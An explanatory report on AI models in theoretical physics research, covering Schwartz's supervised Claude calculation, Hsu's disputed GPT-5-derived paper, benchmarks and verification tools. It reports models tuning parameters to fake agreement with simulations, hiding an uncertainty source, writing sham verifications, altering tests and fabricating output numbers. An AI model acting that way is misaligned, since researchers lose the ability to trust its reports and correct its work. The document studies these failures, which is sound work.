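In QFT-Bench, Liu and colleagues found that the strongest models' derivations almost always supported their correct answers. However, the human experts agreed with Opus 5 on only 73 percent of these judgements, so this finding is much less certain than the correctness scores.

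## How can a finished-looking derivation be wrong?

A research calculation has no answer key, so the only sign of a model's unreported mistake may be a term that looks slightly odd to an expert. Two physicists documented cases of this in the winter of 2025–26. Matthew Schwartz, a particle theorist at Harvard, supervised a model through an entire calculation and described its mistakes. Stephen Hsu of Michigan State University published a paper built on an idea from GPT-5, and other physicists then disputed the paper's central claim.

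### Schwartz's experiment

*Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026) describes two weeks of work with Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. Schwartz wanted to correct a prediction about electron-positron collisions at a point where the usual approximation fails.

The prediction concerns the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles from a collision. It depends on how the momentum is shared among three perpendicular directions. If the shares are λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, which add up to 1, then

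C = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁)

Two back-to-back jets of particles give C = 0, and a perfectly even spray gives C = 1. The simplest calculation with a nonzero C has three outgoing particles. Their momenta add to zero, so they lie in a plane and one of the shares is zero. C reaches its maximum of 3/4 when the other two shares are 1/2 each, so the predicted distribution stops abruptly there.

The next level of approximation adds a fourth particle, which can push C above 3/4. But the result contains the square of ln(C − 3/4), so it grows without limit as C approaches 3/4. Higher levels contain higher powers of the same logarithm. Resummation fixes this by adding up the largest logarithms from every level, which gives a smooth curve.

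Schwartz picked this problem because he was confident he could solve it himself. He first asked the leading models to write the whole paper from one prompt, and they all failed. He then limited himself to giving Claude text prompts, without editing files or pasting in his own calculations. He could paste in output from GPT or Gemini if he had used only text prompts to get it.

Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 drew up a plan together, which Claude divided into 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude saved the result of each task in a separate file so that it could look it up later. The first pass took about two and a half hours, and a 20-page draft was ready by the end of the third day. The final paper took two weeks and more than 110 drafts. Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months without AI, or one to two years with a second-year graduate student.

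Anthropic, which develops Claude, published this account as a guest post on its own website. The company benefits from the claim of a tenfold speed-up, which rests on one physicist's estimate of how long he would have needed. The list of failures is easier to trust because it does not make Claude look good.

### Plots that agreed too well

The first draft looked professional, and its curves matched a computer simulation of the collisions. When Schwartz read it closely, he asked Claude to compare the draft with its task files, and Claude found a wrong formula. He also asked about a term containing ln 3 that seemed off, and Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem". It had been adjusting parameters until the plots matched instead of looking for the mistakes that caused the mismatch. Most of these mistakes were minor, and Claude could fix them once Schwartz pointed them out.

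The curve matched the simulation because Claude had adjusted a few parameters to make it match. Even a wrong formula can be made to fit a simulation this way, so the agreement that had seemed to confirm the derivation was not evidence that it was correct.

A few days later, Claude could find no more errors when asked, and it produced a plot with an uncertainty band. The calculation uses three arbitrary energy scales. An exact result would not depend on them, so physicists vary each scale and use the spread of results to estimate the size of the terms they left out. Claude had left out the variation of one scale because it made the band too wide, and had then smoothed the curve by hand. Schwartz says the plot was too good, but does not say exactly how he noticed. He concluded that he would have to check every step himself. The corrected plot in the final paper looks much like the faked one,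 so a reader could not have told by eye which was correct.

### The wrong central formula

The most serious error was in the factorization formula, on which the rest of the paper depends. Near C = 3/4, an event consists of three jets 120 degrees apart with a little extra radiation. The formula splits the prediction into three parts that can be calculated separately: a hard function for the production of the three jets, a jet function for the spread of particles within each jet, and a soft function for low-energy particles between the jets.

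Claude had copied part of the formula from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz did not notice the problem at first. It took him hours to work out that the error was in the jet functions. He then told Claude that its "collinear sector" was wrong and that it needed to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude did so, and the formula came out right.

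The definition of C shows why the old jet functions could not work. With three equal jets, the shares are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Suppose that extra radiation gives the third direction, perpendicular to the plane, a small share ε, and that the other two directions split the rest equally. Then

C = 3[(1 − ε)²/4 + ε(1 − ε)] ≈ 3/4 + 3ε/2

A small imbalance between the two directions in the plane changes C only at second order, so C depends mainly on how far particles move out of the plane. The resulting paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), contrasts this with heavy jet mass, a related quantity that Schwartz had studied earlier with colleagues. The jet function for heavy jet mass measures the total mass of a jet, regardless of which way the jet spreads. Claude probably copied this jet function from the earlier study, since reviewing that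 study was the first task in its plan.

The paper also gives enough detail to estimate how much harm such a mistake would do. It uses the variable c = (8/3)(C − 3/4) for the distance above the shoulder. For five types of quark, the logarithms in the prediction are proportional to

5.67 ln²c + 7.83 ln c

The new jet functions and the soft function each contain a term with ln 3, and the two terms cancel. If the ordinary jet functions replaced the new ones and nothing else changed, the term from the soft function would be left over, and the result would be

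5.67 ln²c − 4.62 ln c

At c = 0.05, where C is about 0.77, the first expression gives 27 and the second gives 65. The wrong expression has the right form and leading term, so nothing about it looks strange.

Two standard checks would catch this. The hard, jet and soft functions each depend on an arbitrary scale, and that dependence has to cancel in the full result, but it does not cancel with the ordinary jet functions. The coefficients should also agree with those that Catani and Webber derived by another method. Claude did not come up with such checks on its own, so Schwartz had to name them one at a time, and each one exposed bugs in the equations or the code. Claude then needed about five minutes for a check that Schwartz thinks could take a student two weeks.

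The soft function had a similar problem. The draft simply stated that a low-energy particle raises C in proportion to its energy ω. Schwartz thought the setup looked wrong and told Claude to start from scratch. Claude then found that the increase is (3/2)(ω/Q) sin²ψ, where Q is the total energy and ψ is the angle between the particle and the plane. A particle in the plane therefore adds nothing, but the draft had given it full weight. Claude could not finish the integral that followed, so GPT solved it.

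### False verifications and missed terms

Schwartz also asked Claude to verify that its resummed formulas reduced to the known lower-order results. Claude wrote several documents labelled as verification, but they contained coefficients that were not in the paper. One document justified its coefficients by saying they were "constructed to satisfy" the consistency condition it was supposed to test. When Schwartz objected, Claude admitted that this was not a verification. He added a standing instruction that it must either show a calculation or say "I don't know", and he kept asking it to check again until it found nothing new. According to Schwartz, standing instructions help a little, but not enough.

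A simplified formula in the code caused a related problem. Claude had replaced the full resummation with the unresummed result multiplied by a correction called the Sudakov factor. When this factor is set to 1, the product reduces to the unresummed result. The full formula should have the same limit, but the product has it automatically, even if the physics is wrong. Finding the shortcut took hours of debugging.

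Whenever the project used an unusual convention, Claude reverted to the textbook one, even after writing down the project's choice. Schwartz does not report a lasting fix. The final paper's result depends on keeping track of conventions. The variable in its jet functions is a squared mass, while the one in its soft function is a mass, so the soft function's contribution to the ln c coefficient carries an extra factor of 2. A formula without that factor would look normal, but it would change the 7.83 above to 14.06.

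Finally, Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed working. Agreement among all three was a good sign, but in a few cases all of them had missed the same terms. One case involved MS-bar, the standard method for removing infinities from loop integrals. A divergent integral typically produces 1/ε − γ + ln 4π, where ε goes to zero and γ is about 0.577. MS-bar removes the two constants along with the infinite term. None of the models seemed to apply MS-bar correctly, and they could not account for a leftover ln 4π. Schwartz found these cases only because he went through the calculations himself. The three models come from different companies, so checking one company's model with another's does not guarantee independent errors.

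### Slips in the published paper

The published result is better supported than the early plots were. The paper subtracts the logarithms that the formula predicts from the simulation data and examines what is left as c approaches zero. If either coefficient were wrong, the remainder would still contain a logarithm and grow without limit. Instead, it levels off. However, the test leaves the constant term free, so the constant could still be wrong.

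The January version still contains some slips. The paper gives a second formula for C, as a sum over pairs of particles, with a factor of 3/2 in front. For three equal jets this formula gives 3/8, but the correct value, which the paper also gives, is 3/4. The factor should be 3, and the paper uses 3 when it returns to the formula later, without noting the change.

The derivation of the jet contribution also contains two contradictory claims, first that only the component of the motion within the plane contributes and, a few lines later, that motion within the plane contributes nothing. The second claim is correct. The final formula, 12 sin²φ m²/Q² for a jet of mass m that splits at an angle φ to the plane, is right, since it agrees with the short calculation above, but the printed steps do not support it.

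These slips do not change the prediction. But they remained after an expert had supervised every stage of the paper and reviewed many drafts, so his list of errors is unlikely to be complete. The paper's abstract is also slightly inaccurate in crediting Claude with all the calculations, since by Schwartz's own account GPT solved the hardest integral.

### A test that answers a different question

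Hsu's case is different because the core algebra is mostly sound. In ordinary quantum mechanics, the Hamiltonian determines how a state changes but does not depend on the state. In the 1980s, Steven Weinberg considered nonlinear theories, in which it does. Hsu wanted to know whether such theories can be compatible with relativity. He writes in *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI* that he was discussing one of his older papers with GPT-5 when it suggested a new approach and produced the key equation.

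The approach uses a formulation by Tomonaga and Schwinger, in which the state belongs to a slice through space-time. Relativity allows many ways of slicing, so it should not matter whether the slice moves forward first at point x and then at a distant point y, or the other way round. In *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025), this requirement becomes

[H(x) + N(x), H(y) + N(y)] + iħ(δ_y N(x) − δ_x N(y)) = 0

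Here H is the ordinary energy density, N is the part that depends on the state, and [A, B] means AB − BA. The term δ_y N(x) is the change in N at x when the slice moves at y.

The simplest nonlinear theory has N(x) = λ⟨O(x)⟩O(x), where O is some local quantity, ⟨O⟩ is its average in the current state and λ is a constant. If quantities A and B at distant points commute (AB = BA), every term in the condition vanishes and the theory satisfies it. Hsu then argued that the theory fails after all, because nonlinear evolution is not unitary in the usual sense and quantities that commute at first need not commute later.

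Lajos Diósi, a physicist in Budapest, rejects this step in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"* (2026). The evolution operator U depends on the initial state, but for any given initial state it is an ordinary unitary operator. Applying it to two commuting quantities A and B gives

[UAU†, UBU†] = U[A, B]U† = 0

so they still commute. Diósi then recasts the theory in the standard form used for quantum fields and shows that it satisfies the condition. He also found that Hsu had put U and U† in the wrong order in one formula.

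Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London raises a different objection in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that the condition tests whether a theory is local, not whether it is nonlinear. Local here means that the Hamiltonian at each point depends only on quantities at that point.

| Type of theory | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Passes | Passes |
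| Nonlocal | Fails | Fails |

The local nonlinear theory satisfies GPT-5's condition, although Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski showed more than three decades ago that it allows signals faster than light. Suppose Alice and Bob share two spins that always point in opposite directions, and Bob's Hamiltonian is λ⟨Z⟩Z, where Z is +1 for spin up and −1 for spin down. Before any measurement, ⟨Z⟩ is zero, so Bob's spin does not change. If Alice measures her spin and finds it up, Bob's average immediately becomes −1 and his Hamiltonian is no longer zero. This effect requires entangled spins and a measurement, neither of which GPT-5's condition involves.

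Both critics hold that the theory passes the test, contrary to Hsu's conclusion, but they disagree about whether it should. Oppenheim considers the test a bad one because the theory allows faster-than-light signals, which violate relativity. Diósi accepts that the theory allows such signals, but says it deserves to pass because its equations are still consistent for every choice of slices. Later work seems to support the critics. *A relativistic gravitisation of quantum theory?* (2026) mentions an argument that closely matches Hsu's, and says that two replies rebutted it by showing that the condition depends on locality.

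Hsu replied in a comment under Oppenheim's post *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). He noted that a newer nonlinear theory, which David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran designed to avoid faster-than-light influences, fails the condition. He suggested that the condition may therefore be more powerful than Oppenheim thinks, and argued that the question deserves a closer look in quantum field theory. This is a fair defence of the equation, but it does not support the claim about local theories. A referee suggested testing the Kaplan–Rajendran theory, according to the chapter notes for the episode about the paper on Hsu's podcast, *Manifold*.

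The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri takes a middle position in *AI's First Physics Paper*. He calls the central idea neat and thinks the result on the Kaplan–Rajendran theory could be useful, but he also found a gap that the other two critics had not mentioned. In 1994, Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that in more than two dimensions, evolving even a free quantum field between arbitrary slices of spacetime does not generally correspond to a unitary operator. The equation that Hsu started from may therefore not be well defined. Hsu replied that this problem affects evolution over long distances but not small steps. Kajuri then asked Varadarajan, who answered that the small steps are ill-defined as well.

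The paper had gone through more checking than most model output. Hsu used GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen-Max, with one model proposing each step and others checking it, and *Physics Letters B* accepted the paper after peer review. Oppenheim later gave it to GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none of them found the flaw until he pointed to it. GPT-5.1 then called his challenge "exactly the right one". Line-by-line checking can easily miss this kind of error, because most of the lines are correct and the problem is what they are supposed to prove. The Decoder reported that Hsu himself has warned that even experts can miss a model's mistakes.

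Readers of the journal paper would not have known to look for them. Hsu wrote in its acknowledgements that he used the models "primarily to check results, format latex, and explore related work". He credited GPT-5 with the main idea only in a separate article.

### How often models overstate their checks

Both cases involve models from 2025, and neither shows how often the problem occurs. The closest measurements from 2026 come from related tasks and suggest that the rate varies a lot between models. *K-Bench* (2026) tested models on requests that scientists had made to AI agents, and graders tagged answers that claimed more than the work supported. The share of assessments with this tag ranged from 6.4 percent for the best model to 68.2 percent for the worst. A model's general ability predicted its rate poorly. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 5 had almost the same overall quality score, but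 their rates were 9.7 and 32.6 percent, respectively.

A check can also be real but too weak. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), agents wrote programs to calculate how solid objects bend and vibrate, and tested the programs themselves. In the wrong submissions, the most common testing faults were trying too few cases and relying on general properties. GLM-5.2, for example, took the symmetry of a matrix as confirmation that its formulation was right, although a wrong matrix can also be symmetric. In 30 submissions, or 12 percent, the agent dealt with a discrepancy by changing the test or reinterpreting the result. Claude did something similar with Schwartz's plots.

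Models also defend earlier mistakes when they review their own work. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) had three models try to work out the laws of an invented world in stages and then assess their own results. None of the 15 trials succeeded. The most common false claim in the assessments was that the model had completed one of the first two stages.

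Agents also still fabricate results. *PRBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce published physics papers, describes several tasks in which an agent's simulation had problems and the agent filled the output files with made-up or fitted numbers. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests agents on whole research projects, also analyzes how they fail.

The main source of error in derivations may be shifting from algebra mistakes to wrong assumptions. *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory* (2026) reports on one- and two-loop calculations of the strong nuclear force with the Claude models Opus and Fable. The physicists divided the work into short steps that they could verify separately, and left as much of the algebra as possible to established software. They found that the agents made very few algebra mistakes or typos. Most errors occurred when a prompt left out a detail and the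 agent filled the gap with a wrong assumption and carried on.

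## What do algebra software, worked examples and independent checks add?

A computer algebra system can do most of the algebra in a long calculation, but the model still has to set up the problem and interpret the output. Physicists therefore also give models worked examples, and they check the results without relying on the model's account of its work.

### What the software leaves to the model

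An agent that uses such a system writes a command, the system runs it, and the harness adds the output to the conversation so that the model can write the next command. With the toolkit in *BootLoops* (2026), Claude plans each calculation and runs the programs, but the programs compute every number and symbol. When the toolkit lacks an operation, Claude writes a new routine and tests it on cases with known answers.

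The energy of thermal radiation is a good example of what remains for the model to do. To find the energy per unit volume of the light inside a hot oven, a physicist counts the possible light waves at each frequency ν, multiplies by their average energy and adds everything up. With x = hν/kT, this gives

u = 8π (kT)⁴/(hc)³ × ∫₀^∞ x³/(eˣ − 1) dx

where T is the temperature, c is the speed of light, and h and k are Planck's and Boltzmann's constants. To do the integral by hand, expand 1/(eˣ − 1) as e⁻ˣ + e⁻²ˣ + e⁻³ˣ and so on. The nth term contributes 3!/n⁴, or 6/n⁴, and the sum of 1/n⁴ over all n is π⁴/90. The integral is therefore π⁴/15, or about 6.494.

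Someone who writes 3 instead of 3! gets π⁴/30, or about 3.247. The integral is a pure number, so a dimensional check can't catch the mistake. Adding up the values of x³/(eˣ − 1) at x = 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a rough estimate of 6.490, which rules out the wrong answer.

A computer algebra system would not make that slip, but the model still has to supply the factor of 8π. If it omits one of light's two polarisations, it will write 4π instead. The software will then correctly return π⁴/15 for the integral, and a numerical integration will confirm it, but the energy will be half its true value and the final formula will be identical to the one with the wrong integral.

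The model also has to interpret the software's output. Maple, for instance, sometimes warns that its solver may be ignoring assumptions about the variables, and the model has to decide whether that matters. *Solver Agent* (2026), which describes a similar system for string theory, warns that a tool can receive the wrong input and that a well-organised record can still contain a flawed argument.

Conventions are easier to control. *Agentic Diagrammatica* (2026) presents a particle physics tool in which the agent enters each convention in a fixed field and the software validates the entries. This removes classes of silent errors regardless of the model's ability, but only if the agent uses the tool. In *Agentic AI for QCD perturbation theory*, Claude was told to use established packages for calculations of the strong nuclear force, but it often wrote its own routines and needed regular reminders.

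The benefit of algebra software varies a lot between models. Snopov and Magai (2026), in *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics*, tested 15 models on 133 research problems in mathematics, with and without the free system SageMath. Every model did better with it, by 9.7 percentage points on average. Qwen 3.7-Max rose from 42 to 70 percent, while GPT-5.5, which had the highest score, rose from 68 to 75 percent. Kimi K2.7 gained only 1.5 points from 1,421 calls to SageMath, many of which ended in errors or timeouts.

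The strongest models mostly used a few tool calls to confirm an answer they had already derived. Several weaker ones usually used all 15 allowed calls to search for an answer. Tools could also do harm, since models solved four problems only without them. The models with SageMath also had a different prompt and access to its documentation, so the software may not account for all of the improvement.

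### Claude, Maple and worked examples

Hell and Thiele (2026), in *LLMs with in-context learning for Algorithmic Theoretical Physics*, connected Claude Opus 4.6 to Maple and set it nine problems on modified theories of gravity. Each problem was to work out how small ripples behave in a given theory and which of them are true degrees of freedom. The number of degrees of freedom is half the number of initial conditions needed to determine the motion. Claude had to set up the fields, solve the equations for the smooth background, expand the theory to second order in the ripples and eliminate the variables that do not move independently. One problem used a famous model of the early universe, and the other eight were new.

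Hell and Thiele varied the material that came with each problem.

| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | Problems solved | Maple sessions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten worked examples | 60,000 | 5 of 9 | 2 |
| Three varied examples | 18,000 | 5 of 9 | 2 |
| Three examples aimed at earlier mistakes | 24,000 | 7 of 9 | 2 |
| Written instructions without code | 2,000 | 3 of 9 | 9 |

With only the written instructions, Claude made little use of Maple. It tried to infer most of the results by hand and kept starting over.

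The most common serious mistake involved higher derivatives. Suppose that a particle has the Lagrangian (the function from which its equation of motion follows) L = ½q̈². The equation of motion is d⁴q/dt⁴ = 0, which needs four initial conditions, so there are two degrees of freedom. It is tempting to write v for q̇, which turns the Lagrangian into ½v̇². This gives v̈ = 0 and only one degree of freedom, because nothing in the new Lagrangian connects v to q. The correct version enforces the connection with an extra variable λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

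L = ½v̇² + λ(q̇ − v)

With the multiplier λ, the equations are v̈ = −λ, λ̇ = 0 and q̇ = v, which together give d⁴q/dt⁴ = 0 again. With ten examples, Claude failed four problems, and in three of them it left out the multipliers. Maple handles either Lagrangian correctly, so its output doesn't show that one of them describes a different system.

In the fourth, Claude solved the problem correctly for flat space-time, decided the result was too trivial, and switched to curved space-time. With the three varied examples, it failed all three problems about a "flat background" because it took the phrase to mean an expanding universe. A physicist working alongside it would have corrected this at once.

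For the most successful version, Hell and Thiele replaced one example with one that reduced higher derivatives correctly, and added a sentence defining "flat background". The example they removed was the only one of the three with ripples in a scalar field, and Claude left those ripples out in both of the problems it still failed. Its score of seven out of nine is probably higher than it would get on new problems, because Hell and Thiele wrote the new material after seeing it fail these nine. They ran each problem only once, and passed some solutions that skipped the background equations without much effect on the result.

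They rate Claude as about equal to a first-year graduate student. Several problems have special solutions that are easy to overlook, and Claude noticed most of them, which was better than they expected.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics*, compared several ways of choosing one answer from many attempts. They used TPBench, which some of them had helped to build, and collected 50 attempts at each problem. In the most elaborate method, a second copy of the model went through each distinct solution step by step and, where possible, wrote a short program to redo the step in SymPy, a computer algebra package. The results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were:

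| Way of choosing an answer | 14 graduate problems | 11 research problems |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt (average) | 63% | 29% |
| Model grades the solutions | 71% | 27% |
| Most common answer | 79% | 36% |
| Step-by-step check with SymPy | 71% | 55% |
| At least one of 50 attempts is right | 86% | 64% |

On the research problems, at least one attempt was correct for seven problems. Selecting answers with the SymPy check gave the right answer for six of them, and taking the most common answer gave it for four. On the graduate problems, taking the most common answer solved one more problem than the SymPy check. These differences are small, but the check helped the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash more. Its score on the graduate problems was 13 percent for a single attempt, 36 percent with the most common answer and 57 percent with the SymPy check.

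Some of the gain must come from rereading each step, since about one step in six had no SymPy program. SymPy has no general way to handle the tensors of general relativity or the path integrals of quantum field theory. The checker sometimes marked down correct solutions because it could not verify steps that used them.

### Dividing the work among agents

In physics-intern, the harness from Hugging Face, nine agents with different instructions share a written record of the research. A surveyor lists useful methods and known pitfalls, and a planner writes a strategy and a list of tests that the answer must pass. An orchestrator then gives one question at a time to either a researcher, which derives results, or a "computer" agent, which writes and runs Python code.

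Each result starts as a hypothesis and becomes established only after a reviewer has examined the evidence. A senior critic can still challenge it later, and an adjudicator then settles the dispute. At the end, a formatter writes out the answer. In the run with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the reviewing agents produced about as much text as the agents doing the calculations. The adjudicator upheld 60 percent of the challenges to established results.

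With the physics-intern harness, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 rose from 8.0 to 21.4 percent on CritPt, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from 8.6 to 15.7 percent. Better checking is only one possible reason. When Hugging Face ran Kimi without the harness, it reached its output limit before answering 56 of the 70 problems. It got four of the other 14 right. At that rate, it would have scored 29 percent on the full set, more than it did with the harness. The problems it finished were presumably easier than average, but having more room to finish probably explains a good part of the gain. The harness also let the models run code, which had nearly doubled GPT-5's score on the same test. In early trials, the newer GPT models seemed to benefit less from the harness.

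Hugging Face also tried the published CritPt problem, which asks for the fidelity F of a stored quantum state when each gate fails with probability p. On its own, Gemini 3 Flash got it right in 2 of 40 attempts. It usually answered F = 1, which would mean the faulty gates do no damage. A method that combined and compared many attempts succeeded only 35 percent of the time, because it often had to work with attempts that mostly gave the same wrong answer. A simpler harness, in which one manager wrote the instructions for all the other agents, reached 85 percent, and physics-intern solved the problem in all 20 runs.

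### Formal proofs

A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. In *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, Tooby-Smith (2026) set out to add a standard result to Physlib, a physics library written in Lean. He chose a widely cited 2006 paper because he thought it was probably correct, but found that its main theorem was false.

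The theorem concerns theories with two Higgs fields, Φ₁ and Φ₂, each a pair of complex numbers. The potential energy V must have a lower limit, or the theory has no stable state. The 2006 paper in effect tested one direction at a time. If both fields grow by a factor s, V = as² + bs⁴, where a and b depend on the direction. V has a lower limit in that direction if b is positive, or if b is zero and a is not negative. The paper claimed that V is stable if every direction passes this test.

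Tooby-Smith's counterexample is

V = 2 Im(Φ₁†Φ₂) + |Φ₁ − Φ₂|⁴

Here b is never negative. It is zero only when the two fields are equal, and then a is zero too, so every direction passes. But if Φ₁ = (A, 0) and Φ₂ = (A − i, 0), then V = 1 − 2A, which falls without limit as A grows. Each value of A gives a different direction. Along any one of them, V never falls below −A², but that limit gets lower as A increases. Someone who tested the potential numerically by scaling up the fields, one direction at a time, would find nothing wrong.

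The error affects only potentials on the border between stable and unstable, and Tooby-Smith expects it to have little effect on later work. He did not use AI extensively, so the case is evidence for the value of formal checking rather than the skill of models. Still, it is worrying that such an early attempt to formalise a physics research paper revealed a false theorem.

Models have since become good at writing Lean proofs. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) considers a model's proof essentially trustworthy if Lean accepts it, it uses only accepted axioms and it proves the intended statement. Lean cannot check that last condition, or whether the assumptions suit the physical system. The paper's example is a short proof that kinetic energy, ½mv², is never negative. Lean would have accepted the same theorem if someone had defined kinetic energy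 as mv². In the radiation calculation, Lean would reject a proof that the integral is π⁴/30, but it would accept a theorem about the energy with 4π instead of 8π.

Models are weaker at writing definitions. They may add assumptions that make the proof easier, or build the desired property into the definition, so that a theorem with an impressive name proves almost nothing. Approximations are also an obstacle, because a formal statement has to specify what is being approximated and how large the error can be, and physicists rarely write this down.

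Coverage is also still limited. Krippendorf and colleagues mention a project in which physicists used Claude Code and other tools to formalise a quantum field whose particles do not interact. Collisions like the ones Schwartz studied are much more complicated. Krippendorf and colleagues are enthusiastic about formalising physics and have a stake in it, since one of the three works for a company that builds such tools and another helps to run Physlib.

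### What each check misses

Both wrong versions of the radiation calculation give the same formula for the energy, but different checks catch them.

| Check | π⁴/30 instead of π⁴/15 | 4π instead of 8π | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | Missed | Missed | Signs and numerical factors |
| Low-frequency limit | Missed | Caught | Errors that vanish in the limit or enter later |
| Numerical integration | Caught | Missed | Errors in the starting expression |
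| Second method | Caught | Missed | Assumptions that both methods share |
| Second model | Probably caught | Probably caught | Gaps and habits that the models share |

To check the low-frequency limit, the physicist compares the energy at each frequency with the classical result, 8πν²kT/c³. This reveals the missing polarisation but cannot test the integration, which comes later. The second method computes the free energy first and derives the energy from it. This uses a different integral, so it can reveal the integration error, but it starts from the same count of light waves and so repeats the polarisation error. A method that also counted the waves independently would catch both errors.

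A wrong answer can also pass a limit check. In the CritPt problem, the fidelity F has to be 1 when p is zero, and it must not contain a term proportional to p. The wrong answer F = 1 meets both conditions, but it fails at p = 1, where the true fidelity is about 1/4.

Models that check each other's work can miss the same errors, as they did in Schwartz's project, and they can also raise false alarms. In one run of physics-intern, the critic objected to a correct formula, claiming that it gave a fidelity of 6.78 at p = 15/16. The adjudicator redid the arithmetic and got about 0.25.

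The strong-force calculations show how several checks can work together. Infinite terms in the answers have to cancel in known ways, and the answers must not depend on certain arbitrary choices. In the one-loop calculation, every one of these checks exposed a problem. For example, Claude had mixed four-dimensional algebra with algebra for a variable number of dimensions, and had treated the same matrix differently in different steps. In the two-loop calculation, part of the answer grew too fast with the mass of the charm quark because Claude had used two different symbols for that mass.

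Checks on the infinite terms are weaker evidence about the finite part of the answer, which is the part the physicists needed. A collaborator had also done the one-loop calculation without Claude. The two results agreed completely when they were first compared, after the other checks had passed.

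## How did a model compute a nine-loop amplitude, and what does that show?

In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 computed a scattering amplitude to nine loops, one more than physicists had managed. The calculation took a few days and almost no human help. The amplitude belongs to a simplified theory related to the theory of the strong nuclear force. About three weeks earlier, Matt von Hippel, a former particle theorist, had publicly challenged AI companies to do this calculation.

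### The simplified theory

The theory is called planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills. Yang-Mills theory, which Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills introduced in 1954, underlies the modern description of the forces between particles. The N=4 version adds four symmetries that relate particles of different spin, the most that a theory without gravity can have. "Planar" means that physicists let the number of colours (the charges of the strong force) grow without limit, so only diagrams that can be drawn flat without crossing lines matter.

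The theory does not describe real particles, but some of its results also apply to them. Dixon and Li (2026), in *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory*, give an example involving the Higgs boson and three gluons, the carriers of the strong force. The most complicated part of the real-world result, which has the most nested integrals, matches the simplified theory's result through three loops.

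In most quantum field theories, the corrections eventually grow so fast that adding more loops makes the result worse. Dixon and Li expect the sum to converge in planar N=4 if the coupling g² is below 1/16. Each correction should eventually be about −16g² times the one before. For the amplitude Claude computed, this ratio was still changing at eight loops in some regions, so a ninth term is useful to the people who study it.

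The nine-loop amplitude describes six gluons. With four or five gluons, the symmetries of the theory fix the answer, so six is the first case that requires substantial calculation. At L loops, the answer consists of functions built from 2L nested integrals. Dixon and Liu (2023), in *An Eight Loop Amplitude via Antipodal Duality*, estimate that the number of functions needed to write the answer grows about fivefold with each extra integral, or about 25-fold with each loop.

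### The bootstrap with three unknowns

The textbook way to compute an amplitude is to draw every diagram and do the integrals, which is infeasible at eight or nine loops. *Planar N=4 at High Loops and Large Multiplicity* (McLeod, 2020) describes the alternative, called the bootstrap. Physicists skip the integrals and look for a function with all the properties the amplitude must have. They write the answer as a sum of all the allowed functions, each multiplied by an unknown number, then turn the properties into linear equations for those numbers.

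To do this, they record each function as a string of letters, called a word. For example, the word for ½ ln²u is uu. The function's derivative is ln u times the derivative of ln u, so the last letter is u, and the remaining ln u gives the first. At L loops, every word has 2L letters.

One loop is small enough to do by hand. The easiest quantity is a form factor, which describes how a disturbance produces particles, in this case three. It depends on u, v and w. Each is the squared mass of one pair of particles divided by the squared mass of all three, and they add up to 1. The alphabet has six letters. Two of them are

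a = √(u/vw) and d = (1 − u)/u

The letters b and c are like a, and e and f are like d, with v or w in the place of u. There are 36 words of two letters, and three conditions cut them down:

1. The first letter must be a, b or c. The function can only jump where the mass of a pair, or of all three particles, is zero. The letter d vanishes at u = 1, where no jump can occur. This leaves 18 words.
2. The letters a and d never stand next to each other, and neither do b and e, or c and f. This leaves 15.
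3. The particles are interchangeable, so words that turn into one another when particles swap places have the same number in front.

Three unknowns remain.

| Unknown | Words that share it |
|---|---|
| x | aa, bb, cc |
| y | ab, ba, ac, ca, bc, cb |
| z | ae, af, bd, bf, cd, ce |

In the known results for this form factor, the last letter is always d, e or f, so x = 0 and y = 0. The value of z comes from the limit in which two particles fly almost parallel, where physicists can predict the behaviour by other means. It is −2. The full answer, which Dixon (2025), in *Another 8 loop form factor*, writes out, is

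−2(ae + af + bd + bf + cd + ce)

A second form factor, for a different kind of disturbance, uses the same words but has other conditions on the last letter. No word ends in d, e or f, so z = 0. The parts in front of a final a, b and c must also add up to zero, which gives x + 2y = 0. The parallel limit sets y = 1, so x = −2.

If someone mixed up the two cases and imposed both sets of conditions on the last letter, x, y and z would all be zero. That contradicts the parallel limit, so the equations would have no solution. At higher loops there are far more conditions than are needed to fix the unknowns, so a wrong sign or a misplaced letter will usually produce a similar contradiction. A forgotten condition tends to leave some unknowns undetermined, which is also easy to notice. Schwartz's calculation had no similar built-in checks for errors.

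The equations are simple, but there are many of them. To reach eight loops for the second form factor, Dixon and Li joined 1,495 possible first halves to 403 possible second halves, which gave 602,485 unknowns. A computer solved for them using remainders after division by a ten-digit prime, which keeps the numbers short and avoids rounding. With the prime 101, for example, −2 appears as 99, and someone who knows the answer is a small whole number can read it back as −2.

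### Eight loops by a detour

Physicists took the six-gluon amplitude from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023. Caron-Huot, Dixon, von Hippel and colleagues (2019) computed it at six and seven loops.

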